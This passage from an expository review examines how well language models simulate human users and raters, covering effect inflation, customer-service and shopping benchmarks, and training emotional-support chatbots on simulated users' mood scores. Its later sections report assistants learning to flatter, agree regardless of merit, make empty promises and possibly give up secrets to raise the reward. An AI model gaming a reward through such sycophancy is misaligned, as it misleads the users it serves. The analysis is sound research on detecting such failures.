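Larger projects have reproduced many more published effects. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, 73–81% of main effects (the overall effects of a manipulation) were reproduced, compared with 46–63% of interaction effects, where the size of one effect depends on something else, such as the participant's age. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) reports a wider gap in research on media effects, reproducing 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of interactions.

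The difference matters for simulated users because many mood and context effects are interactions. The rainy-day effect, for example, was supposed to disappear when the interviewer mentioned the weather. A simulator may reproduce an overall drop in ratings without reproducing the conditions under which it occurs.

Cui and colleagues also found that the simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. Of the experiments that had found no significant effect in people, 68–83% produced one in the models, though some of those human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. A simulator may therefore well show a clear effect of mood or question order, even though the best current human estimates are close to zero.

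Part of the inflation may come from the standardized effect sizes that Cui and colleagues used, which depend on how much answers vary as well as how far they shift. Suppose an irritating delay lowers ratings by 0.4 points in both people and simulators, but the standard deviation is 1.6 among people and 0.6 among simulators. The standardized effects are 0.25 and 0.67, so the simulator's effect looks 2.7 times as large even though its ratings fell by the same amount. An effect ratio should therefore use rating points, or divide both shifts by the human standard deviation. Low variation probably also explains some of the strangest figures from Park and colleagues, such as a standardized effect of 9.25, compared with 0.78 in people, in a study of how generous gifts seem.

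Some models don't inflate effects. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of whom saw an AI-generated credibility label beside each headline. They simulated a counterpart to each rating and analyzed both sets the same way. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in a small Llama model's. These percentages grow with the square of the effect, so the Llama model's standardized effect was roughly eight times the human one, and GPT-5.2's was slightly below it. Unlike a bad mood, a credibility label is relevant to a headline's accuracy, but the comparison shows that the ratio of simulated to human effects in one model can't be assumed for another.

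Replication rates can also look good because the published experiments are in the training data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this less directly by comparing people with their "digital twins". Each twin is a model prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and it responds to new questions as that person. The study used a well-known organ-donation scenario word for word. Participants either started as donors and could opt out or started as non-donors and could opt in. The starting status had no detectable effect on people's choices but a strong effect on the twins' choices. Among those who started as donors, 61% of people and 88% of twins stayed donors.

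In a similar scenario about green electricity, Peng and colleagues changed the names of the energy companies. This time the default had a large effect on people but no significant effect on their twins. The researchers suggest that the organ-donation study is better represented in the training data. Other differences between the scenarios could also explain this, but findings from newly written shopping choices fit the training-data explanation. Adding a product that was clearly worse than another made people more likely to choose the better one, but had no such effect on their twins.

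Models can also react too little when a small change of wording alters what a question means. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that such changes shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, GPT-4's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur is a Llama model trained further on data from psychology experiments. A simulator that overstates a textbook effect may still miss a difference that matters to a real user.

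### Writing about a feeling before answering

No published study appears to prime a simulated user and then have it rate a conversation. The nearest is Fan's *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), which builds on an experiment by Peng and colleagues with 1,000 people and their digital twins. Participants wrote about either a time they felt grateful or their morning routine. In a second version, they wrote about either an event they could control or one they could not. All then answered questions about themselves on seven-point scales.

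Fan repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B playing 100 of these people. The table gives the effect of the emotional writing task in scale points. The figures for control are decreases in the feeling of control.

| What participants rated | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Digital twins (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *After writing about gratitude* | | | |
| Gratitude | 0.81 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Feeling uplifted | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
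| Concern for others | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| *After writing about lack of control* | | | |
| Feeling of control | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Fatigue | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Desire for predictability | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Both simulators exaggerated the feeling that the writing task was meant to produce. The effect on the feeling of control was twice the human effect for Llama and more than three times the human effect for the twins. This may be because a model that has just written about helplessness gives ratings consistent with its own text. On the measures furthest from the writing task, the twins showed more concern for others after writing about gratitude, which people did not, but both simulators showed a smaller effect than people did on desire for predictability.

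A conversation rating is even more distant, because it concerns the assistant rather than the participant's state of mind. The results give some reason to expect that an unrelated memory would change a simulated user's reported mood a lot and its rating of the assistant very little, though this is an extrapolation because every question in the experiment was about the participant. An assistant that got a user to recall a friend's kindness might then improve its rating less than the user's warm reply suggested.

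Fan also found that removing the writing task changed the answers. Without it, the model reported as much fatigue as after writing about lack of control. Some of the fatigue questions refer to describing the event, so they made little sense without one. A researcher who compared primed simulators with ones that had written nothing would have concluded that the prime did not affect fatigue.

Adding the emotion to the model's activations was not a reliable substitute for the writing task. Fan could match the gratitude task's effect on reported gratitude by choosing the right strength, but even the weakest setting for lack of control produced too large an effect. Steering in the opposite direction, towards feeling in control, lowered desire for predictability, which the writing task had not reliably changed. Matching a simulator's reported mood to people's therefore doesn't guarantee the right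 effect on its other answers.

### Correcting a simulator with human data

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out when simulated answers can count as evidence about people. Researchers often show that a model matches people in some experiments and then rely on it in others. Hullman and colleagues accept this approach for exploring ideas and choosing which experiments to run, but not for confirming an effect.

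To replace people outright, a simulator would have to meet two conditions. The situations of interest must not be in its training data, or its success on the tested ones will overstate how well it does on new ones. Its errors must also not distort the researcher's estimate, which high accuracy alone does not ensure. In one cited simulation, a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%.

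For mood and context effects, the second condition fails whenever the effect ratio differs from 1. A bias that shifts all ratings equally cancels out when we compare the cheerful and gloomy experimental conditions, but an overreaction to gloom changes the difference between them.

A small human sample can correct such errors. In a method called prediction-powered inference, people and the simulator both respond to a shared sample of cases, and the simulator alone responds to a much larger one. Applied to the effect of a manipulation, it gives:

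corrected effect = human effect in shared sample − λ × (simulator's effect in shared sample − simulator's effect in large sample)

Suppose a leading question raises people's ratings by 0.3 points in the shared sample, while the simulator's ratings rise by 1.0 there and by 0.9 in the large sample. With λ at 1, the corrected effect is 0.3 − (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.2. The simulator's exaggeration cancels out because it affects both samples. The remaining 0.1 difference suggests that the shared conversations happened to be slightly more sensitive to the question than usual. The better the simulator predicts people's answers, the closer λ should be to 1. At 0, the formula ignores the simulator. The two samples must represent the same population of cases.

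Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far improved precision only modestly. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two social surveys with 100 human answers, the gain was up to 14%. At that rate, an experimenter who needed 700 people per group to detect a small mood effect would still need about 620.

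This correction fixes an average effect, but training requires a reliable score for each conversation. Hullman and colleagues also describe a method that learns to predict the simulator's error from the features of each case and subtracts it. A developer could in principle apply this to the reward, for example by deducting points when the assistant asks a leading question. But training changes how the assistant behaves, and a correction learned from early conversations may not fit later ones, so people would have to keep rating new conversations during training.

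## Ratings of whole conversations: customer service and clothes shopping

Most experiments on mood and context use short questions, gambles or invented dilemmas. In two projects, people and simulated users instead held whole conversations with the same kinds of assistant, one in customer service and the other in an online clothes shop. These projects measure how simulators respond to good and bad service rather than to mood. A developer needs to know this first, because a simulator's mood effect is hard to interpret if its ratings barely follow the quality of the service.

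### People in place of the simulated customer

Zhou and colleagues used tau-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. Each of its 165 tasks has an instruction for the customer, a database of bookings or orders, and company rules that the agent must follow. In one task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A language model normally plays the customer, and at the end a program checks whether the database has changed as it should.

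In the study, 451 people recruited online played the customer. Three separate groups each worked through all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

After each conversation, the participant filled in a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient it was, whether it asked too many questions, how much effort the questions took to answer, whether it felt human-like and how smooth the exchange was. The participant also rated the agent's overall performance from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use it again.

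The User-Sim Index sums up how closely a simulator resembles people, on a scale from 0 to 100:

User-Sim Index = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + task outcomes + ratings) ÷ 6

The first four parts count features of the customer's messages, such as the share that contain "please" or "thanks". Each feature gets a score:

feature score = 100 × 2 × the smaller value ÷ (simulator's value + human value)

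People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a score of 48 on a scale where equal shares would score 100. The outcomes part compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated customers and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. For the ratings part, Zhou and colleagues converted every survey answer to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the distance between the model's answers and people's, and subtracted the average from 1.

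DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 76.0. The six parts of its score, in the order of the formula, were 45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3. People compared with other people scored 92.7. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Four simulators specially trained to imitate users or behave like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Zhou and colleagues attributed these low scores to trouble following complicated instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

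Ratings make up only a sixth of the index, so the index is a poor guide to which simulator to use as a rater. Of all the models, Claude 3 Haiku gave ratings closest to people's (78.3), but it ranked 26th of 31 overall.

### Generous raters and insensitive raters

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with people's on each question. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points out of 5. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were higher by 0.83 steps on a five-option scale, or 21%. Its ratings of human-likeness were higher by 1.11 steps on a three-option scale ("no", "partially" and "yes"), or 55%. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

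According to the study, people and models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 was therefore rating conversations it had not taken part in, which makes it more like an LLM judge than a simulated user rating its own conversation.

A difference in averages is evidence of level bias, which cancels out in training if it is the same for every conversation. On human-likeness it can't have been the same, because GPT-5.1 had no room to go higher when a person answered "yes" and could go up only one step when a person answered "partially". An average rise of 1.11 steps is possible only if GPT-5.1 answered "yes" in at least 11% of conversations where the person had answered "no". The lowest ratings must have risen the most, which shrank the gap between a "no" and a "partially", so GPT-5.1 was insensitive as well as generous on this question.

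For the overall score, the published averages leave both possibilities open, and so does the ratings part of the index. Suppose people give four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5. One simulator gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives every conversation a 3. Both are wrong by one point on average, a quarter of the scale, so both score 75. Training an assistant on the first simulator's ratings would work as well as training it on people's, but the second simulator's ratings would teach it nothing. The general-purpose models all scored between 69 and 78 on this part, and any of them could be either kind. Correlating each model's ratings with people's across conversations would tell the two apart.

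People scored 97.4 on the ratings part, which is surprisingly high. One step of disagreement on a three-option question counts as half the scale, so people would have had to agree almost perfectly to reach that score. The figure may compare group averages rather than individual ratings, in which case it makes the models look worse than they are.

The order of the answers could also explain part of the generosity in the ratings. Six of the eight questions list their answers from worst to best, and the models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favored the last option. If GPT-5.1 does the same, it would lean towards "yes", "absolutely yes" and 5 regardless of how well the agent did. Answer order can't be the whole explanation, because the question about completing the task also puts the best answer last. Reversing the lists would show how much answer order inflates the ratings.

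The automatic check can't replace human ratings, because the two often disagreed. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. Their survey ratings were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed. Later audits found faults in some of the tasks and checks, which explains some of the disagreement. Customers also see only what the agent tells them, not the database. Human ratings are the right benchmark for a simulated user's ratings, but in this study they were a poor measure of whether the agent changed the right booking.

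### Missing frustration

Simulated customers were usually easier to serve. The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human customer replied "No" and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized, asked the agent to help find the right booking, and told it to add three bags to the wrong one.

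Zhou and colleagues report that people used more accusatory language than any simulator. Their counts are less convincing than the example, because they cover all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A word list can also miss annoyance, since "Wrong reservation" contains no emotional word. In a comparison on 50 tasks, words such as "frustrated" and "annoyed" appeared in 1.3% of people's messages and 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's.

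On those 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues also prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and emotional words became rarer, at 0.7%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people in the study may have been calmer than real customers, since they had no trip or parcel of their own at stake. The quality control may also have removed some ratings affected by mood. GPT-5 checked each session, partly on whether the survey answers reflected the conversation, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the sessions that passed. This helps screen out careless participants, but it could also exclude someone who marks down a good agent after a bad morning. In a test on 51 sessions, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that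 a researcher had accepted.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

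### A good shopping assistant and a bad one

Tau-bench has no deliberately poor agent, so the study can't show how far ratings should fall when service gets worse. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google, 2026) includes one. Its dataset contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for shoes, tops, trousers or coats as if for themselves. A random 80% of the shopping tasks went to a helpful assistant and the rest to a bad one.

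The bad assistant had a poorer product search and instructions to be subtly unhelpful. It occasionally misread keywords, repeated questions the shopper had already answered, and added fun facts. In one conversation about black heels for a wedding, it mentioned that brides in some cultures wear black shoes.

Afterwards, participants went back through the conversation and ticked what they had felt at each turn. They also answered questions about the conversation as a whole. A value of 1 in the table would mean that every participant ticked the box at every turn.

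| | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Frustrated | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Confused | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Conversation felt natural | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The differences in satisfaction and frustration are highly significant, but even the bad assistant frustrated few people. A simulated user that expressed frustration whenever service was poor would overstate the human reaction. The setting may have made people more forgiving, though. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in *ConvApparel*, a summary for Google's research blog, say participants knew they were using an experimental prototype that might perform badly. They did not know there were two assistants.

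### What a reader can tell from the transcript

Meshi and colleagues could check their LLM judge against what the users themselves had reported, whereas the usual comparison is with people who have read the same transcript.

The judge correctly rated users of the good assistant as more satisfied and less frustrated, but it exaggerated the gap by giving them higher satisfaction and lower frustration than they had reported. Some of the exaggeration may come from the scales, since the judge rated from 1 to 5 while users either ticked a box or left it blank.

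Agreement on individual cases was much weaker. Meshi and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of cases that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also asked people who had not taken part to judge the users' feelings from the transcripts.

| Kendall's tau between | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and users | 0.165 | 0.168 |
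| Human observers and users | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| LLM judge and human observers | 0.579 | 0.485 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.165 means the judge and the users ordered about 58% of pairs the same way, when guessing would give 50%. The judge and the human observers agreed on about 79%.

Human observers did no better than the judge, so the problem probably lies in the transcripts rather than in language models. The transcripts leave out much of what users feel. Some of this may be mood, since a request for sneakers doesn't show that the shopper slept badly. Noise in the ratings probably also contributes, since people's answers vary even when they rate the same question twice within an hour.

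A judge that sees only the text is unaffected by moods the user never expresses, but it also misses most of the satisfaction a developer wants to increase. It can still compare two assistants correctly over hundreds of conversations, because errors in individual scores largely average out. During training, errors average out less in any one comparison. In Suh and colleagues' setup, the algorithm compared only five conversations about the same task at a time.

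### Meeting an unfamiliar assistant

A simulator built from real conversations may have learned only how users respond to one assistant. An assistant keeps changing while it is trained with the simulator, so the simulator constantly has to respond to behavior that wasn't in its data. To test for this, Meshi and colleagues propose counterfactual validation. The experimenter builds a simulator from conversations with the good assistant only, has it talk to the bad one, and compares its behavior with that of real people who used the bad one.

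They tried three simulators, all based on Google's Gemini models. The prompted simulator had only written instructions. At every turn, the example-based simulator also received the three human conversations most similar to the current one. The third was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the shoppers' messages. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each assistant.

Meshi and Goldman say the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two simulators, like real shoppers, showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations with the bad assistant than with the good one, even though they had no data on the bad one.

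The table shows how much each simulator's behavior with the bad assistant differed from people's, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of people but 10% of simulated users finish within three turns, the gap at that point is 0.6. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

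| Distance from people | Prompted | Example-based | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Words written | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Criticisms | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Recommendations rejected | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The example-based simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on 10 of the 11 measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on 9. In the reverse test, from the bad assistant to the good one, the example-based simulator was closer than the prompted one on 9 of the 11. Meshi and colleagues had too few conversations with the bad assistant to fine-tune a simulator on them.

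A simulator fine-tuned on the whole dataset, including conversations with the bad assistant, matched people less closely on 8 of the 11 measures than the one fine-tuned only on conversations with the good assistant. More relevant data should have helped, so results may vary considerably by chance between training runs, which is a reason for caution about the finer differences.

The LLM judge inferred these simulators' satisfaction and frustration from what they wrote; none of them rated the assistant. A simulator therefore counted as frustrated if it wrote like a frustrated customer. Even the better simulators could be told apart from humans. A classifier trained to spot simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and a simpler one that used only words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

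The fine-tuned simulator did well here, while those in the tau-bench study did badly, probably because their training didn't match the test as closely. Meshi and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of shopping conversation that they tested, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave small models trained on other material detailed roles to play.

The prompted simulator stayed patient even though its prompt told it that its emotions would probably become more negative if it made no progress, and that it could leave when annoyed. GPT-5-mini likewise didn't use more emotional words when told to show frustration after errors. Yet the model that Tak and colleagues told to pretend to be afraid stopped gambling. Perhaps a model can act on a named emotion immediately, but can follow a rule about when to become annoyed only if it detects that things are going badly. Meshi and Goldman offer the simpler explanation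 that most language models have learned to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play someone easily frustrated.

### More kinds of assistant

A test with only one bad assistant is narrow, but in *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) had people shop for shoes with ten more assistants, each with a different manner. They kept four of these out of the simulators' training data. The domain expert was dry and technical. The empathetic listener began every reply by validating the shopper's feelings. The efficient matchmaker was limited to 40 words and used no greetings. The enthusiastic rambler gushed and told irrelevant stories.

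The study criticizes a common way of building simulators that behave as a developer wants. A language model reads each old conversation to the end and labels it, for example, as "ends up frustrated". The simulator then learns to write the user's messages from that label, but the label already reflects what the old assistant did.

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that recommends one of two items. Shoppers buy one item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the other 20%. If the old assistant recommended each equally often, half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the better item should sell it 80% of the time. But a simulator that draws its outcomes from the old labels still buys 50% of the time, so the simulation doesn't show the improvement.

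Their alternative is a simulator that writes down the user's current state before each message, based only on the conversation so far. One version also sees the assistant's instructions. Another starts with a fixed trait, such as low patience, that determines how quickly the simulated user's mood worsens. The table gives the percentage of conversations that a language model labeled as having negative sentiment.

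| | Domain expert | Empathetic listener | Efficient matchmaker | Enthusiastic rambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Trained on labels for whole conversations | 18.0 | 16.5 | 26.8 | 14.5 |
| Updates its state each turn | 14.5 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Updates its state, sees assistant's instructions | 13.6 | 8.5 | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Told that it "ends frustrated" | 77.4 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 75.2 |
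| Low patience, updates its state | 38.6 | 9.8 | 32.4 | 14.6 |

The simulator that was told it "ends frustrated" is frustrated six to ten times as often as people (a very large level bias) and about equally often with every assistant (almost no sensitivity), so its ratings would be useless for training.

The simulator in the second row is wrong in a less obvious way, overstating one contrast and understating another. People showed negative sentiment 3.8 percentage points more often with the matchmaker than with the listener, while the simulator did so 10.3 points more often, for an effect ratio of 2.7. Between the expert and the listener, people differed by 5.3 points and the simulator by only 1.5, for a ratio of 0.3. The ratios are rough, because each human percentage has a margin of error of three to four points and the 3.8-point difference could be chance. Still, a developer who measured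 only one of these contrasts would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

The simulator with the closest match sees the assistant's instructions, which real shoppers never see. It may also be less reliable in training than in this test, because training changes the assistant's behavior while its written instructions stay the same.

The low-patience simulator responds strongly to kindness. It became frustrated in 38.6% of conversations with the expert but only 9.8% with the listener. Among people, the listener's advantage was about 5 points, and tone doesn't explain all of it, because fewer of the listener's conversations left the shopper's task unresolved (76%, compared with 89% for the expert). The gap may well be larger among impatient people than among people in general, but the study had no separate group of impatient people to check this. If impatient people are harder to soothe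 than the simulator, an assistant trained on the simulator would learn to rely too much on sympathetic phrases.

Developers can't always guess what annoys people, either. An assistant called the patient guide only ever offered two options and ended every reply by asking which the shopper preferred. It drew negative sentiment in 14.1% of human conversations, about as often as the deliberately bad assistant (14.0%).

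### Annoyance that has nothing to do with the service

Annoyance at bad service is a proper reason for a low rating, so a simulated user should mark down an assistant that misreads a request and rambles about brides. Neither project changed the raters' mood with something unrelated to the service, such as a parking ticket.

A simulator's reaction to the service doesn't reliably predict its reaction to an irrelevant mood, either. It could overlook most of what matters in the service and still respond to the mood. Prompted simulators stayed patient with an assistant designed to annoy them, but Qwen-3-8B changed its moral ratings by more than a point when Saim and Jiang added a single emotional word.

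The shopping data may nevertheless allow a test on people. Each participant had four tasks, each randomly assigned to one of two assistants, so some people used the good assistant straight after the bad one and others used it after another good conversation. Leftover irritation could lower their ratings of the good assistant, while contrast with the bad one could raise them, so the two effects could partly cancel out. One complication is that participants didn't know there were two assistants and could reasonably hold the earlier failure against what they took to be the same product.

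If everyone did their tasks one after another, about 500 good conversations would have followed a bad one and about 2,000 would have followed a good one. If these conversations are treated as independent, that is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between the two groups' ratings, about the size of the current estimate for mood and life satisfaction. No published analysis appears to have made this comparison. Simulated users could rate the second conversation in each of the same pairs with the first still in their context, which would provide the simulated effect needed to calculate an effect ratio.

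## Training on a simulated user's feelings

In the customer-service and shopping studies, a simulated user's frustration was a by-product of the service. Some developers of supportive chatbots go further and use the simulated user's mood as the reward in training. But a simulated user's mood may improve in response to things that would not improve a person's, and the assistant may discover them during training.

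### From a character to a reward

RLVER, the system that Wang and colleagues built at Tencent, begins by having a language model invent a character from three sample remarks and some personality traits. The model gives the character a name, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a background story, such as a conflict at work, around one of eight hidden intentions, which include getting advice that really helps, a critical look at what went wrong, or sincere praise. The background also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood.

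After each reply from the assistant, the simulator (DeepSeek-V3) writes down what the assistant was trying to express, whether this suits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It uses these notes to raise or lower the emotion score by up to 10 points, then writes the character's next message to match, without revealing the hidden intention. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, with the character saying thank you and goodbye, when it reaches 0, or after a fixed number of turns. The final score becomes the reward.

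The simulator's instructions define the score as how much the character enjoys and engages with the conversation, so the score is closer to satisfaction with the chat than to general mood.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. They used GRPO with groups of four conversations, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each result with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. With each algorithm, they trained one assistant that wrote out its thoughts before replying and one that replied directly.

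| | Average final emotion score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 |
| PPO, replies directly | 61.7 |
| PPO, thinks first | 79.2 |
| GRPO, replies directly | 68.3 |
| GRPO, thinks first | 72.0 |

The best of these assistants reached the top score in 42% of conversations, up from 2% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, averaged 82.4 on the same test. The best assistant also improved from 37.8 to 62.1 in everyday small talk with simulated users, and was nearly as good at mathematics as before.

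### Praise for an unheard idea

DeepSeek-V3 also labeled the tactics in the assistants' replies. During training, the best assistant began to use praise much more often, and its attempts to address the character's deeper feelings became about eight times as common. It rarely gave advice at any stage. Early in training, almost every tactic lowered the emotion score, but by the end praise and empathy reliably raised it.

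In one published example, the simulated user plays an employee who presented an idea at a meeting, where the boss dismissed it as lacking depth. The employee's hidden intention is to get sincere praise. The best assistant said that speaking up took courage and was a form of leadership, but it never asked what the idea was in any of its four replies. The PPO assistant that replied directly offered to go through the idea in a document that evening. The employee answered that it would feel even better to hear that someone believed in them.

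The second assistant, whose instructions were to talk like a friend, also suggested getting something to eat together. A person would eventually notice that the assistant never came, but the simulated user's conversation ends before then.

Flattery doesn't raise the assistant's score with every character. Of the 500 training scenarios, 57 have a character who wants praise and 66 have one who wants to hear that they were not at fault. Another 132 have characters who want a critical analysis or help reflecting on themselves. To score well, the assistant has to work out what each character wants. But when a character wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, agreeing raises the score whether or not they are right, and the assistant has heard only their side of the story.

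### Anger, trust and a realistic target

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks two states instead of one, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The first is negative emotion, which may be anger, sadness or wariness depending on the scenario. The second is the user's relationship with the assistant, roughly how much they trust it. A user can calm down without trusting the assistant more, which a single score would not show.

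RLVER's main training scenarios are all about emotional support. EIBench has 2,222 scenarios of four kinds: comforting someone, refusing a demand, making up for the assistant's own mistake, and getting to know a stranger.

Each scenario has a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure for both states. The final score measures how far the conversation has moved between them:

progress = (final value − starting value) ÷ (target value − starting value)

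If a customer's anger starts at 80 with a target of 40 and ends at 60, progress on anger is 0.5. If trust rises from 20 to 50 with a target of 60, progress on trust is 0.75. The final score is the average of the two, about 0.63. When a state gets worse, the calculation uses the failure point instead of the target and gives a negative number. Progress is capped at 1, so this score gives the assistant no reason to please a user beyond the realistic target.

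To guard against superficial tactics, the simulator's instructions also require it not to accept apologies too quickly, to limit how much vague niceties calm an angry user, and to reduce a tactic's effect after its second or third use. Such instructions don't always work. For example, the simulated shopper in *ConvApparel* was too patient.

In the scenarios about refusing a demand, the score doesn't directly measure whether the assistant refuses. As published, the simulator's prompt contains only the user's side, and only the assistant is told what it must not concede or reveal. In one scenario, a woman wants a friend, played by the assistant, to take her side against someone else in their group. The assistant has promised not to tell anyone that this third person's mother is in hospital. Since the score consists only of the woman's emotion and trust, an assistant that took her side or revealed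 the secret would lose points only if she disliked it. Training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on such scenarios from −21.4 to +0.2 (on a scale from −100 to 100), but the score can't show how much of this gain came from giving in.

### When the reward arrives

RLVER gives every reply in a conversation credit for the final score. Zhu and colleagues add credit for each turn:

turn credit = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in trust ÷ 100)

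advantage of a reply = advantage of the conversation + 15 × (its turn credit − average turn credit in the conversation)

Suppose a user has quarreled with a colleague and starts with an emotion score of 40. To keep the example to one number, assume that negative emotion falls by exactly as much as trust rises. The other conversations in the group end at about 44 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a conversation that ends at 48 has an advantage of 0.5.

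| Assistant's reply | Change in score | Advantage, final score only | Advantage, with turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Points out the user's own mistake | −6 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Helps plan an apology | +4 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Ends with "I'm so proud of you" | +8 | +0.5 | +1.4 |

When only the final score counts, the comforting last line leads training to encourage all four replies, including the unwelcome remark about the user's mistake. Without that line, the score would have ended at 40 and the advantage would have been about −0.5, so training would have discouraged all four, including the useful ones.

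Turn credit identifies more precisely which reply pleased the user. It reinforces the last line almost three times as strongly as before, and it now discourages pointing out the mistake, even though the apology may have depended on that reply. A reply that hurts at first and helps later gets less credit under this method than under a final score.

If the reward were the average score over all turns, moving the compliment to the beginning would raise it from 41.5 to 47.5 without changing the final score. If the reward counted only rises in the score, the assistant could increase it by upsetting users and then consoling them. This conversation would earn 14 points, even though the score rose by only 8 overall. Turn credit avoids this problem by also counting falls.

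In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, scored −22.4 before training, −4.9 after training on the final score alone, and +22.4 with turn credit. When they didn't subtract the average, turn credit also changed how whole conversations compared with each other, and the model reached only +10.0. They conclude that a final score alone gives the assistant too little information. But RLVER's score rose more than fivefold with that kind of reward, so whether a final score is enough may depend on how easy the simulated user is to please.

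*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) credits a reply for its delayed effects by looking at several later turns. It counts the personal values that a simulated user expresses, such as self-direction, instead of positive emotion. Kim, Mok and colleagues had noticed that a sentiment classifier gave a perfunctory "Thank you" a positivity score of 0.758, and gave only 0.583 to a message in which someone admitted that change would be hard but committed to it. A reward based on that classifier would favor polite thanks over an honest commitment to change.

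### Are emotion scores harder to exploit?

Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable and deterministic because the simulator works out each change in score through written reasoning about the character's persona, goals and conversation so far. They argue that this avoids the opacity of reward models trained on human preferences, and that a wide variety of characters makes the model being trained less likely to learn exploits, which they call reward hacking.

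A reward in mathematics is verifiable when a program can check it against the right answer, but an emotion score has no right answer. A developer can find errors by reading the simulator's reasoning and seeing whether the score fits it. But a language model wrote both, and how strongly warmth or flattery affects them needs to be measured. Models can be very sensitive to emotional wording, as Saim and Jiang found with moral ratings.

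Wang and colleagues' direct evidence against reward hacking is that the assistants did not get their higher scores simply by writing more. Zhu and colleagues found that the untrained model's replies kept getting longer over a conversation, but their trained assistant's did not. This rules out one crude exploit, but flattery, agreement and empty promises remain untested.

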